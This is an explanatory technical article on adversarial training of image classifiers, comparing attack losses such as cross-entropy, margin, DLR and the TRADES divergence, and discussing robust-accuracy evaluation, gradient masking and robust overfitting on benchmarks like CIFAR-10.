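# The attack loss in adversarial training and its effect on learned robustness

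## Adversarial training and the place of the attack loss in it

Adversarial training is a method of training machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. At each training step, an algorithm searches near each training input for a version that the current model gets wrong, and the model then learns from that version. The search tries to maximize a function that measures how badly the model is doing, called the attack loss. The simplest choice is to reuse the model's training loss, but the method does not require this. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and lists uses from medical image segmentation to malware detection and language models. The usual testbed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

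### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier for K classes turns an input x into K raw scores z_1, …, z_K, the logits, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_i e^(z_i)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the labelled class y. This loss is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on y, and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

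*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x as a perturbed input x + δ that the model assigns to another class, that lies within a distance ε of x, and that is still a valid input (for an image, one whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1). Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and under the ℓ2 norm it is Euclidean distance. The usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8.

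People hardly notice such a change, yet an ordinarily trained network has no defence against it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, includes one such network for comparison. It correctly classifies 94.78% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

### One step of training

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

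min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, ℓ is a loss, and E is the average over inputs and their labels. The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation of each input while the parameters stay fixed. The outer problem is to find parameters that keep the loss low under those perturbations. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) notes that finding the exact optimum of the inner problem is NP-hard. In practice, an attack therefore approximates it.

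The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD (which, despite its name, climbs here). It starts from a random perturbation inside the permitted region. It then computes the gradient of the attack loss with respect to δ, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by a step α in that direction:

δ ← proj( δ + α · sign( ∇_δ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ) )

Taking the sign suits the ℓ∞ norm because the norm limits each pixel value separately, so the loss increases most steeply when every value moves by the full step. The projection returns any value that has left the allowed region to its boundary. Gowal and colleagues used a step of 2/255, so a pixel value that had already moved by 7/255 would reach 9/255, and the projection would return it to 8/255.

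After ten such rounds they stopped the search and kept the result, δ̂. The parameters θ stay fixed during the search. The algorithm then evaluates the training loss at x + δ̂, computes its gradient with respect to θ, and takes one step of ordinary gradient descent. When the algorithm returns to an image, it starts the search over, because the parameters have changed and the old perturbation may no longer fool the model. The search adds a lot of computation, since every parameter update requires ten extra forward and backward passes through the network.

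### The two places where a loss enters

Adversarial training uses a loss twice, once to update δ and once to update θ. The general algorithm of Zhao and colleagues has separate loss functions for the attack and for training, and the two can take different labels.

The attack loss can be separated from the training loss because Gowal and colleagues treat δ̂ as a constant in the parameter update, which means that they do not propagate gradients back through the search. The attack loss affects the update only through the perturbed image x + δ̂, so it can be replaced without changing the rest of the code. TRADES, a popular variant introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, uses different losses for the attack and for training. Its attack maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's outputs on the perturbed and original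 images, so it does not use the label. Its training loss is the cross-entropy on the original image plus that divergence multiplied by a weight.

When the attack loss and the training loss are the same, Danskin's theorem offers a justification for holding the perturbation fixed. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) cites the theorem, which states that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the objective at the maximising point, so one can solve the inner problem, plug in the solution and differentiate. But PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly, and the same paper acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply. The paper instead justifies the procedure empirically. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that the inexactness can matter, because a non-optimal point can yield a gradient of zero,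 which stalls training.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a 2023 finding that even when the attack finds the exact worst-case example, a gradient step computed there can raise the robust loss. This can happen when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, because a step that lowers the loss at one of them may raise it at another.

If the attack loss differs from the training loss, Danskin's theorem gives no support, because δ̂ approximately maximises a different function. The case for a different attack loss has to start from the purpose of the attack, which is to cause a wrong prediction.

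### Why the error itself cannot serve as the attack loss

The natural objective for both the attacker and the defender is the 0-1 error, which is 1 if the predicted class differs from the label and 0 otherwise. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) begin with the min-max problem in this form and note that gradient methods cannot handle it because the 0-1 error is discontinuous. At almost every δ, a tiny change leaves the prediction the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD would never leave its starting point. At the decision boundary, the error jumps and there is no gradient.

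Both sides therefore need a smooth substitute, but with different properties. For training, an upper bound on the 0-1 error is enough, because a low bound guarantees a low error. Cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms is such a bound, because a misclassified example has p_y of at most 1/2 and so a loss of at least 1.

Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so an attack that increases it does not necessarily increase the error. Robey and colleagues show that the bound can become arbitrarily large at a perturbed input that the model still classifies correctly. They conclude that attacker and defender must optimise different objectives, and have the attacker maximise the largest wrong logit minus the true one, a margin that is positive exactly when the model errs. Their argument proves that cross-entropy can mislead an attack, but how often it does so on real networks is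 an empirical question.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be named because it can miss adversarial examples that exist. Any attack therefore gives an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and of two attacks at the same radius, the one that yields the lower figure is closer to the true value.

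Papers on new defences long relied on PGD with settings of their own choosing. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take that choice away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- an automatic form of PGD on the cross-entropy, which halves its step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm on a rescaled logit difference, the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
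- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An example counts as robust under AutoAttack only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model of Madry and colleagues had a comparatively small drop, from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack remains the standard tool behind RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

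The attack used to measure robustness should also be stronger than the one used in training, and of a different kind. Otherwise a model can score well by adapting to one search procedure. Gowal and colleagues trained with 10 steps of PGD, chose among checkpoints with 40 steps, and computed their final results with runs of 100 and 200 steps, using several restarts and three different losses. One large model trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently, reached 71.08% accuracy against 20-step PGD but only 60.63% against the stronger set of attacks.

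A fixed set of attacks can be an inadequate test because a new defence may happen to defeat all of them. In a 2019 checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and colleagues call for a diverse set of attacks, attacks adapted to the defence, and evidence that the attacks have converged.

### Gradient masking

The drop in the MART model is a mild case of gradient masking. The model looks robust because its misleading gradients keep the attack from finding adversarial examples that exist. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three kinds of defence that necessarily cause gradient masking. Some break the gradient with non-differentiable or numerically unstable operations, some randomise the network or its input and therefore the gradient, and some chain so many evaluations together that the gradient vanishes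 or explodes. Such defences were once common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a single conference and circumvented seven.

One extreme case among the models Croce and Hein tested is a network with a "k-winners-take-all" activation, which passes on only the largest values in each layer, so the output can change abruptly as the input changes. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 79.28%. FAB, which relies on gradients, did not lower this accuracy because it found no adversarial examples. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, lowered it to 20.44%, and RobustBench now lists 7.40% after further restarts. When an attack without gradients does so much better than one with them, gradient masking is the likely reason.

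Masking can occur without any unusual component, and it can depend on the attack loss. Another model in the same evaluation kept 89.48% accuracy when the attack maximised cross-entropy but 0.00% when it maximised the targeted DLR loss. If tested with cross-entropy alone, the model would have appeared to be the most robust CIFAR-10 network.

### Robust overfitting

A second trap lies in the choice of when to stop training. Ordinary networks tend to keep improving on test data, or at least not to get worse, however long they train. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images went on falling.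 This is robust overfitting. It appeared on all four datasets that they tried:

| Dataset (ℓ∞ radius) | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (8/255) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove the effect, and no other single remedy clearly beat keeping an earlier checkpoint. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the 43.4% error reported for TRADES. However, when Gowal and colleagues stopped both methods early using a separate validation set, TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy and PGD training reached 50.80%. Either way, the difference between the methods is about one point, much smaller than the eight-point difference between checkpoints. Comparing two attack losses without controlling for stopping time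 is therefore nearly useless.

### The current record

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench lists this result for a large network that *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

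*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of the models on RobustBench, ranks a version of the same network as the most robust, with a higher figure of 75.28%. This version adds an operator from *MeanSparse* (2024) that blocks small variations of each internal feature around its mean, which also interferes with the gradients that an attack needs. RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to the operator lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it.

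The same scaling-law study showed people attacked images, and they classified about 90% correctly, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original label. The ceiling on accuracy under attack is therefore below 100%. The study estimates that matching human accuracy by scaling up current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations.

Much of the progress in robust accuracy since Madry and colleagues' 44.04% has come from data and scale. Gowal and colleagues' largest architecture reached 57.20% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.88% with extra images, a gain of almost nine points without a new attack loss.

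### Strong attacks, useful examples, robust models

The strength of an attack, the usefulness of its examples for training and the robustness of the finished model are separate properties, so a better attack loss does not necessarily produce a better model. Researchers can measure an attack's strength by running it on a fixed model at a given radius and seeing how far the accuracy falls. Strength does not determine how useful the examples are for training, which depends on what the parameters learn from them. Rice and colleagues used the same ten-step attack with the same loss throughout training, and late in training further updates on its examples made the model less robust on test images. The finished model's robustness also depends on its size, its data and when training stops, and only a separate, stronger attack can measure it. A new loss that finds more errors in existing networks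 is a better tool for testing them, but researchers have to train models with it to learn whether it is also better for training.

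## The losses an attacker can maximise and the gradients they give

PGD moves an input in the direction that raises the attack loss fastest, so comparing attack losses largely means comparing their gradients. The common attack losses all depend on the input through the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient of each one is a weighted sum of logit gradients:

∇L = Σ_j w_j ∇z_j, with w_j = ∂L/∂z_j

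Here ∇ means the gradient with respect to the input, so ∇z_j describes how the score of class j responds to a change in each pixel value. These logit gradients depend on the network and the input but not on the attacker's choice of loss, which affects only the weights w_j. A positive weight pushes a class's score up, and a negative weight pushes it down.

### Cross-entropy

Writing out the softmax turns the cross-entropy into a difference of two terms:

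−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

Its derivative with respect to z_j is p_j for every wrong class and p_y − 1 for the true class. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the quantity 1 − p_y equals the sum of the wrong-class probabilities. Each wrong class can therefore take its own share of the true-class term:

∇(−log p_y) = Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇z_j − (1 − p_y) ∇z_y = Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇(z_j − z_y)

The vector ∇(z_j − z_y) points in the direction that raises the logit of wrong class j fastest relative to that of the true class. A cross-entropy attack adds these vectors for all the wrong classes, weighting each by the probability the model currently gives that class. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 and "frog" 0.01, the dog vector gets thirty times the weight of the frog vector.

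According to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), this spread lets the attack explore several directions at once but makes it hard to concentrate on any one of them.

### The true-class probability

An attacker can also drop the logarithm and maximise −p_y. When the true label is known, this is the same objective as maximising the total probability of the wrong classes, since that total is 1 − p_y and the constant 1 has no gradient. The chain rule gives

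∇(−p_y) = p_y ∇(−log p_y) = p_y Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇(z_j − z_y)

This is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the positive number p_y. The gradients of cross-entropy, the negated true-class probability and the summed wrong-class probability therefore point in the same direction at every input. The three losses also reach their maximum at the same perturbation, because each rises whenever p_y falls.

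The gradients of −p_y and cross-entropy have the same direction and differ only in length. When p_y is 0.01, the gradient of −p_y is a hundred times shorter than that of cross-entropy. When p_y is close to 1, the two gradients are almost equal, and both are short because the wrong-class probabilities are small. The logarithm of the summed wrong-class probability, log(1 − p_y), also has a gradient in this direction, equal to the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y / (1 − p_y). Dividing by 1 − p_y cancels the factor that shrinks the cross-entropy gradient as p_y approaches 1, so the gradient keeps a useful length even for a confident model.

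Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic all of these losses would produce the same sequence of perturbed images from the same starting point. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD would also produce the same sequence for each loss, because the losses rise and fall together and so trigger the same changes of step size. The gradient's length does matter if an attack takes unnormalised gradient steps or uses momentum that adds up raw gradients from several steps, or if the computer rounds a very short gradient to zero.

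### The margin loss

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested several alternatives to cross-entropy in 2017 and had the most success with the margin loss. If m is the wrong class with the highest logit, the loss and its gradient are

z_m − z_y and ∇(z_m − z_y)

The weights are +1 for class m, −1 for the true class and 0 for all others. A margin attack therefore pushes towards a single wrong class, and the weights do not shrink when the model is confident. If another wrong class overtakes m during the search, the attack switches to that class.

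The margin is closely related to cross-entropy. Adding log p_m to −log p_y cancels the softmax denominators and leaves z_m − z_y, so the margin loss is the sum of an attack away from the true class and an attack towards the strongest wrong one. Xie and colleagues propose a variant, the probability margin p_m − p_y, whose gradient combines the same two attacks with changing weights:

∇(p_m − p_y) = p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_m ∇(log p_m)

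Through the softmax denominator, every logit influences this gradient, although the loss itself compares only two classes.

### A four-class example

Suppose a network outputs these logits for a cat image that has only two pixel values. The last column shows how each wrong class's logit changes relative to the "cat" logit when the first or second value increases.

| Class | Logit | Probability | ∇(z_j − z_cat) |
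|---|---|---|---|
| cat (true) | 1.61 | 0.50 | – |
| dog | 0.92 | 0.25 | (1, 1) |
| frog | 0.41 | 0.15 | (−2, 1) |
| deer | 0 | 0.10 | (−2, 2) |

The cross-entropy gradient weights the three directions by their probabilities:

0.25 · (1, 1) + 0.15 · (−2, 1) + 0.10 · (−2, 2) = (−0.25, 0.60)

For −p_cat, the result is half as long, (−0.125, 0.30), because p_cat is 0.50. The margin loss uses only the dog direction, (1, 1).

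A sign step on either of the first two losses lowers the first pixel value and raises the second, but a sign step on the margin raises both. The steps differ on the first pixel because frog and deer together outweigh dog in the cross-entropy gradient, although dog is the closest rival. The probability margin has the gradient (0.19, 0.40), so in this case its sign step also raises both pixel values.

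### Confident models and the scale of the logits

Multiplying all logits by a positive constant c preserves their order, and therefore every prediction, but changes the cross-entropy gradient to c Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇(z_j − z_y), where the probabilities p_j are computed from the scaled logits.

In the example, multiplying the logits by 20 reduces the dog probability from 0.25 to about 0.000001, and the frog probability is about 27,000 times smaller than that. The gradient is roughly (0.00002, 0.00002), which is very short but has the same direction as the margin gradient. A sign step still works because the sign of a tiny positive number is +1.

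At a factor of 30, the cat probability rounds to 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the weight p_y − 1 becomes zero and the gradient loses its true-class term. At a factor of 200, all the wrong-class probabilities are too small for the format to represent, so every weight is zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

Dividing the logits by 20, by contrast, makes the four probabilities 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, so a cross-entropy attack pushes almost equally towards every wrong class, even those with the lowest logits. The scale of the logits thus affects both the length and the direction of the cross-entropy gradient.

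Croce and Hein demonstrated the rounding problem on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained in 2019 by controlling its level sets. With the original logits, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant and changed nothing else in the network, PGD found many more adversarial examples.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that the same network appeared to have 79.12% robust accuracy after 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy, but only 40.07% with the margin loss. AutoAttack gives 39.77%.

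Cross-entropy gradients can also be zero in models that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this in its attacks on classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked an oval on a ballot, which had been trained in the ordinary way.

Very small logits can also weaken an attack. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, studied 19 robust CIFAR-10 networks, including one by Jin and Rinard whose highest predicted probability never reached 0.51. Automatic PGD on the cross-entropy left this network with 52.34% accuracy. When they divided the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplied them by a tuned constant, the same attack left it with 18.29%. They attribute the difference to the loss barely changing from one step to the next when all the probabilities are similar. The nearly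 equal weights on all the wrong classes may also contribute.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) applied a similar correction to attack a defence that weights training examples by their distance from the decision boundary. The defence looked robust under standard PGD, but rescaling the logits by a constant inside the attack removed much of that apparent robustness.

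### Choosing the scale automatically

A fixed constant suits some inputs better than others. A 2023 loss called MIFPE (for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors") divides the logits by the current gap between the two highest and applies cross-entropy. The attack treats the gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. After the division, the top two logits always differ by 1, so the top class is about 2.7 times as probable as the second.

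Yu and colleagues derive a better factor, c. Until the attack succeeds, the part of the gradient that raises the runner-up against the true class has the weight c(1 − p_y). Increasing c shrinks 1 − p_y, so the weight is largest at an intermediate value of c, which their version recomputes at every step. The gain over MIFPE is small, usually below 0.1 points, but both losses do well. On one large CIFAR-10 network, the new version gave 65.95% robust accuracy after 100 steps, against 65.87% for AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 steps.

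Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage over plain cross-entropy to smaller rounding errors. This explanation fits the level-set network but is less convincing for ordinary robust models. MIFPE lowered the measured accuracy of the TRADES network from 55.21% to 53.27%, yet Schwinn and colleagues found that most robust networks had an average confidence of only about 0.67, and at that level the weights are far too large to round to zero.

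A change in the gradient's direction may explain more of the gain. When the top two logits are far apart, dividing the logits by that gap flattens the probabilities and spreads the gradient's weight over many classes. As the image approaches the decision boundary, the gap narrows, the probabilities sharpen, and the weight concentrates on the runner-up class.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss so that the scale would have no effect at all. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z_π1, z_π2, z_π3 and so on, it is

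DLR = −(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant scales both by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither. The loss is between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and positive for a misclassified one.

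The input gradient is independent of the scale too. For a correctly classified input it is

∇DLR = [ ∇(z_π2 − z_y) − r ∇(z_π3 − z_y) ] / (z_y − z_π3), with r = (z_y − z_π2) / (z_y − z_π3)

A DLR attack pushes towards the runner-up, as a margin attack does, but also pushes the third class down. In the cat example, r is 0.58 and the gradient is (1.79, 0.35), both at the original logit scale and with logits 200 times larger. At the larger scale, the margin gradient would keep its direction but become 200 times longer. Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could therefore in principle mask the margin gradient as well.

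DLR requires a third logit, so it cannot be used on a classifier with two classes. For this case, *Busting the Paper Ballot* kept only the numerator, which is the margin loss, and its attacks then worked.

A targeted version replaces the strongest wrong class with a chosen class t and uses a different denominator:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

With the original denominator, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class of a correctly classified image. The new denominator avoids this but needs at least four classes.

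Normalising the margin does not always help. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared seven ways of rescaling the logits on CIFAR-10, and the plain logit difference beat them all, including targeted DLR. But the network was conventionally adversarially trained, and DLR is most useful on networks with unusual logits.

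### Targeted losses and MultiTargeted

A targeted attack fixes the wrong class in advance. One option is to maximise log p_t, with the gradient

∇(log p_t) = Σ_{j≠t} p_j ∇(z_t − z_j)

A targeted cross-entropy attack mirrors the ordinary one. It raises the target class against all the others, with most of the weight on whichever other class is currently the most probable, which at first is normally the true class. Once the target has nearly all the probability, the weights on the other classes shrink and progress stops. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) identifies this saturation as a problem for attackers who want their examples to fool other networks as well, and proposes to keep increasing the logit margin.

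The other option is the targeted margin z_t − z_y, with the gradient ∇(z_t − z_y), which keeps the same target class t throughout the search. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) turned it into an untargeted attack called MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. The attack runs a separate search for each wrong class and succeeds if any search succeeds.

An example with a one-dimensional input and three classes shows the advantage of MultiTargeted. Moving right brings class 1 closer to overtaking the true class, but it cannot do so within the permitted region. Moving left eventually lets class 2 overtake the true class. PGD on the ordinary margin targets whichever wrong class has the highest score at its random starting point. If it starts in the right half, it stops at the right-hand edge with the input still correctly classified. Each random start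 has a 50% chance of success, so two starts succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one start for each wrong class and always succeeds in this example.

The same thing happens with random linear classifiers. In a million trials with three classes and two starts, PGD on the margin found an existing error 96.16% of the time, while MultiTargeted always found one. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, PGD's rate was 92.39%.

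Gowal and colleagues prove that running a separate search for each wrong class, maximising its logit minus the true class's logit, finds the worst perturbation for any model that is linear across the permitted region, provided that the region is convex. Each logit difference is then linear, so gradient ascent can maximise it without getting stuck. The ordinary margin is the maximum of these differences and can have a separate peak at each edge of the region.

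Adversarially trained networks are often close to linear around an image. With equal numbers of gradient computations, MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues to 44.05%, against 44.51% for tuned PGD. For the TRADES network the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. On a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ordinary PGD did slightly better, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, against 88.43% for MultiTargeted. That network is far from linear around its inputs, and many random starts with one loss worked better there than a search for each class.

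Gao and colleagues also object to the maximum in the ordinary margin, because it uses only one target class per step and can miss errors towards the others. In their 20-step test on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy fooled the network on 48.27% of images, the ordinary margin on 49.13% and separate targeted margins on 51.36%. Searching every class is slow when there are hundreds, so their attack tries only the few highest-scoring wrong classes and stops once one search succeeds. It performed about as well as AutoAttack in 3% of the time.

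### The divergence used by TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive TRADES by dividing the robust error into two parts. The first is the ordinary error on unaltered inputs. The second, the boundary error, covers inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their training objective has a term for each:

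min_θ E[ −log p_y(x) + β · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ_j p_j(x) log( p_j(x) / p_j(x + δ) ), and the weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets the balance between accuracy on unaltered images and robustness to attack. On a small CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.53% to 50.64% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 91.31% to 81.72%.

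For the attack, the original prediction p(x) is a constant, and the gradient is

∇KL = Σ_j ( p_j(x + δ) − p_j(x) ) ∇z_j(x + δ)

Replacing p(x) with the one-hot vector for the true class gives the cross-entropy gradient. The TRADES attack is therefore a cross-entropy attack that uses the model's prediction on the clean input as a soft label.

When δ is zero, the two predictions are identical, so every weight is zero and so is the gradient. The loss that the attacker wants to maximise is at its global minimum at the original image. PGD started there would never move, so Zhang and colleagues first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the pixel values.

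The noise then influences where the search goes. If it shifts the cat probability from 0.50 to 0.49 and the dog probability from 0.25 to 0.26, the weights are −0.01 and +0.01, and the next step tends to enlarge that shift. If it shifts them the other way, the attack may begin by making the model more confident in the correct class, because the divergence grows whichever way the output changes.

### How the losses compare on fixed models

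Croce and Hein compared three attack losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Under automatic PGD, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

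Averages like these depend heavily on a few networks with large failures. Schwinn and colleagues, who also used automatic PGD, found that the differences are uneven across networks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the networks they tested, from Mustafa and colleagues, Jin and Rinard, Engstrom and colleagues, Rice and colleagues, and Carmon and colleagues.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
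|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa (very large logits) | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Jin and Rinard (very small logits) | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% |
| Engstrom | 51.77% | 52.27% | 53.09% |
| Rice | 56.89% | 55.36% | 56.00% |
| Carmon | 61.73% | 60.61% | 60.88% |

Of these three losses, the margin loss was strongest on 12 of the 19 networks, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three. On networks with ordinary logits, the losses usually differed by only one to three points. DLR's better average in the larger comparison is therefore due in large part to its protection against extreme cases.

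Schwinn and colleagues also noticed that untargeted attacks caused only a few kinds of misclassification, mostly within pairs such as cat and dog or car and truck. They built a loss called Jitter to make the search more varied. It rescales the logits, measures the Euclidean distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, and adds random noise to the output. Jitter was stronger than the other three losses on all 19 networks and reduced the accuracy of Jin and Rinard's network to 7.54%.

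### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss gives the logits of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class weights of equal size, but the gradients of those logits can have very different lengths. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can send an attack in the wrong direction. In its one-dimensional example, moving left raises the wrong class's logit enough to cause an error. Moving right lowers the true class's logit steeply, but it also lowers the wrong class's logit and never causes an error. At the starting point, the true logit's gradient dominates the sum of the two, so PGD moves right and fails. An attack on the wrong class's logit alone would move left and succeed.

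Ma and colleagues measure this imbalance in real networks using the pixels where the gradients of the margin's two terms have opposite signs. They compare the total gradient over the pixels where one term's gradient is larger with the total over those where the other's is. Four defences had a much higher imbalance than standard adversarial training. On all four, raising the strongest wrong logit alone fooled the network more often than maximising the full margin. The full margin worked better on the network with standard adversarial training. Cross-entropy did not avoid the problem, since it performed almost the same as lowering the true logit alone on the imbalanced networks.

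Their remedy, the Margin Decomposition attack, uses only one of the two terms in its first steps and then switches to the full margin. The term it starts with alternates from one restart to the next. Of 17 defences based on adversarial training, the attack lowered the robust accuracy of six by over two points more than the best existing single attack did. Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing, which trains a model on softened labels, as a major cause of the imbalance. The usual tests for gradient masking do not detect this imbalance.

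### Alternating between losses

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses on 25 robust networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each attack took 100 steps of fixed size, starting from the unaltered image. The margin loss was the strongest single loss on 22 networks and cross-entropy on two, with a tie on the last. The differences were sometimes large, with one network keeping 66.67% accuracy under cross-entropy but 60.40% under the margin loss. They conclude that no single loss is reliable enough, and that an evaluator cannot know in advance which one will work best on a new network.

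They then divided the same 100 steps between two losses. Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin or DLR made a stronger attack than either loss alone on all 25 networks. With the margin as the second loss, accuracy was lower than under the better of the two losses alone by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching between the margin and DLR barely strengthened the attack. The gradients may explain this, since the margin and DLR both push mainly towards the runner-up class, whereas cross-entropy spreads its push across classes and can lead the search to a region that a margin attack would not have reached.

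Xie and colleagues later compared four losses on 29 of the top networks on RobustBench. Their probability margin loss was the strongest on every network, lowering robust accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more than the best of cross-entropy, margin and DLR. The advantage was largest on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. But the loss missed many errors when used alone. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 69.49% when they used the loss with standard PGD and 68.43% when they combined it with the two-stage search of Ma and colleagues. Adding a targeted DLR attack lowered it further to 67.91%.

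## When a higher loss does not mean a misclassified example

An attack can miss an adversarial example because gradient ascent stops short of the highest loss in the permitted region. Even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss one, because the model may classify the highest-loss input correctly while misclassifying another input in the region. Robey and colleagues argue that cross-entropy attacks have this second, more fundamental flaw and that adversarial training inherits it.

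### An upper bound helps only the defender

With natural logarithms, the 0-1 error is at most the cross-entropy loss divided by log 2, so a low loss gives the defender a guarantee. For example, if the average worst-case loss is 0.07, attacks succeed on at most about 10% of the examples. But a high loss does not guarantee the attacker a misclassified example.

Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs of a model. With ten classes and an offset of 0.01, they are:

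| Output | True class | One wrong class | Each of the other eight | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | correct | 2.21 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | wrong | 0.71 |

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the true class, and with ten classes that probability can be low and still be the highest. An attack that maximises cross-entropy can therefore choose a perturbation that leaves the example correctly classified over one that causes a misclassification, if the first gives the true class a lower probability. The attack then fails, even though another permitted perturbation would have succeeded.

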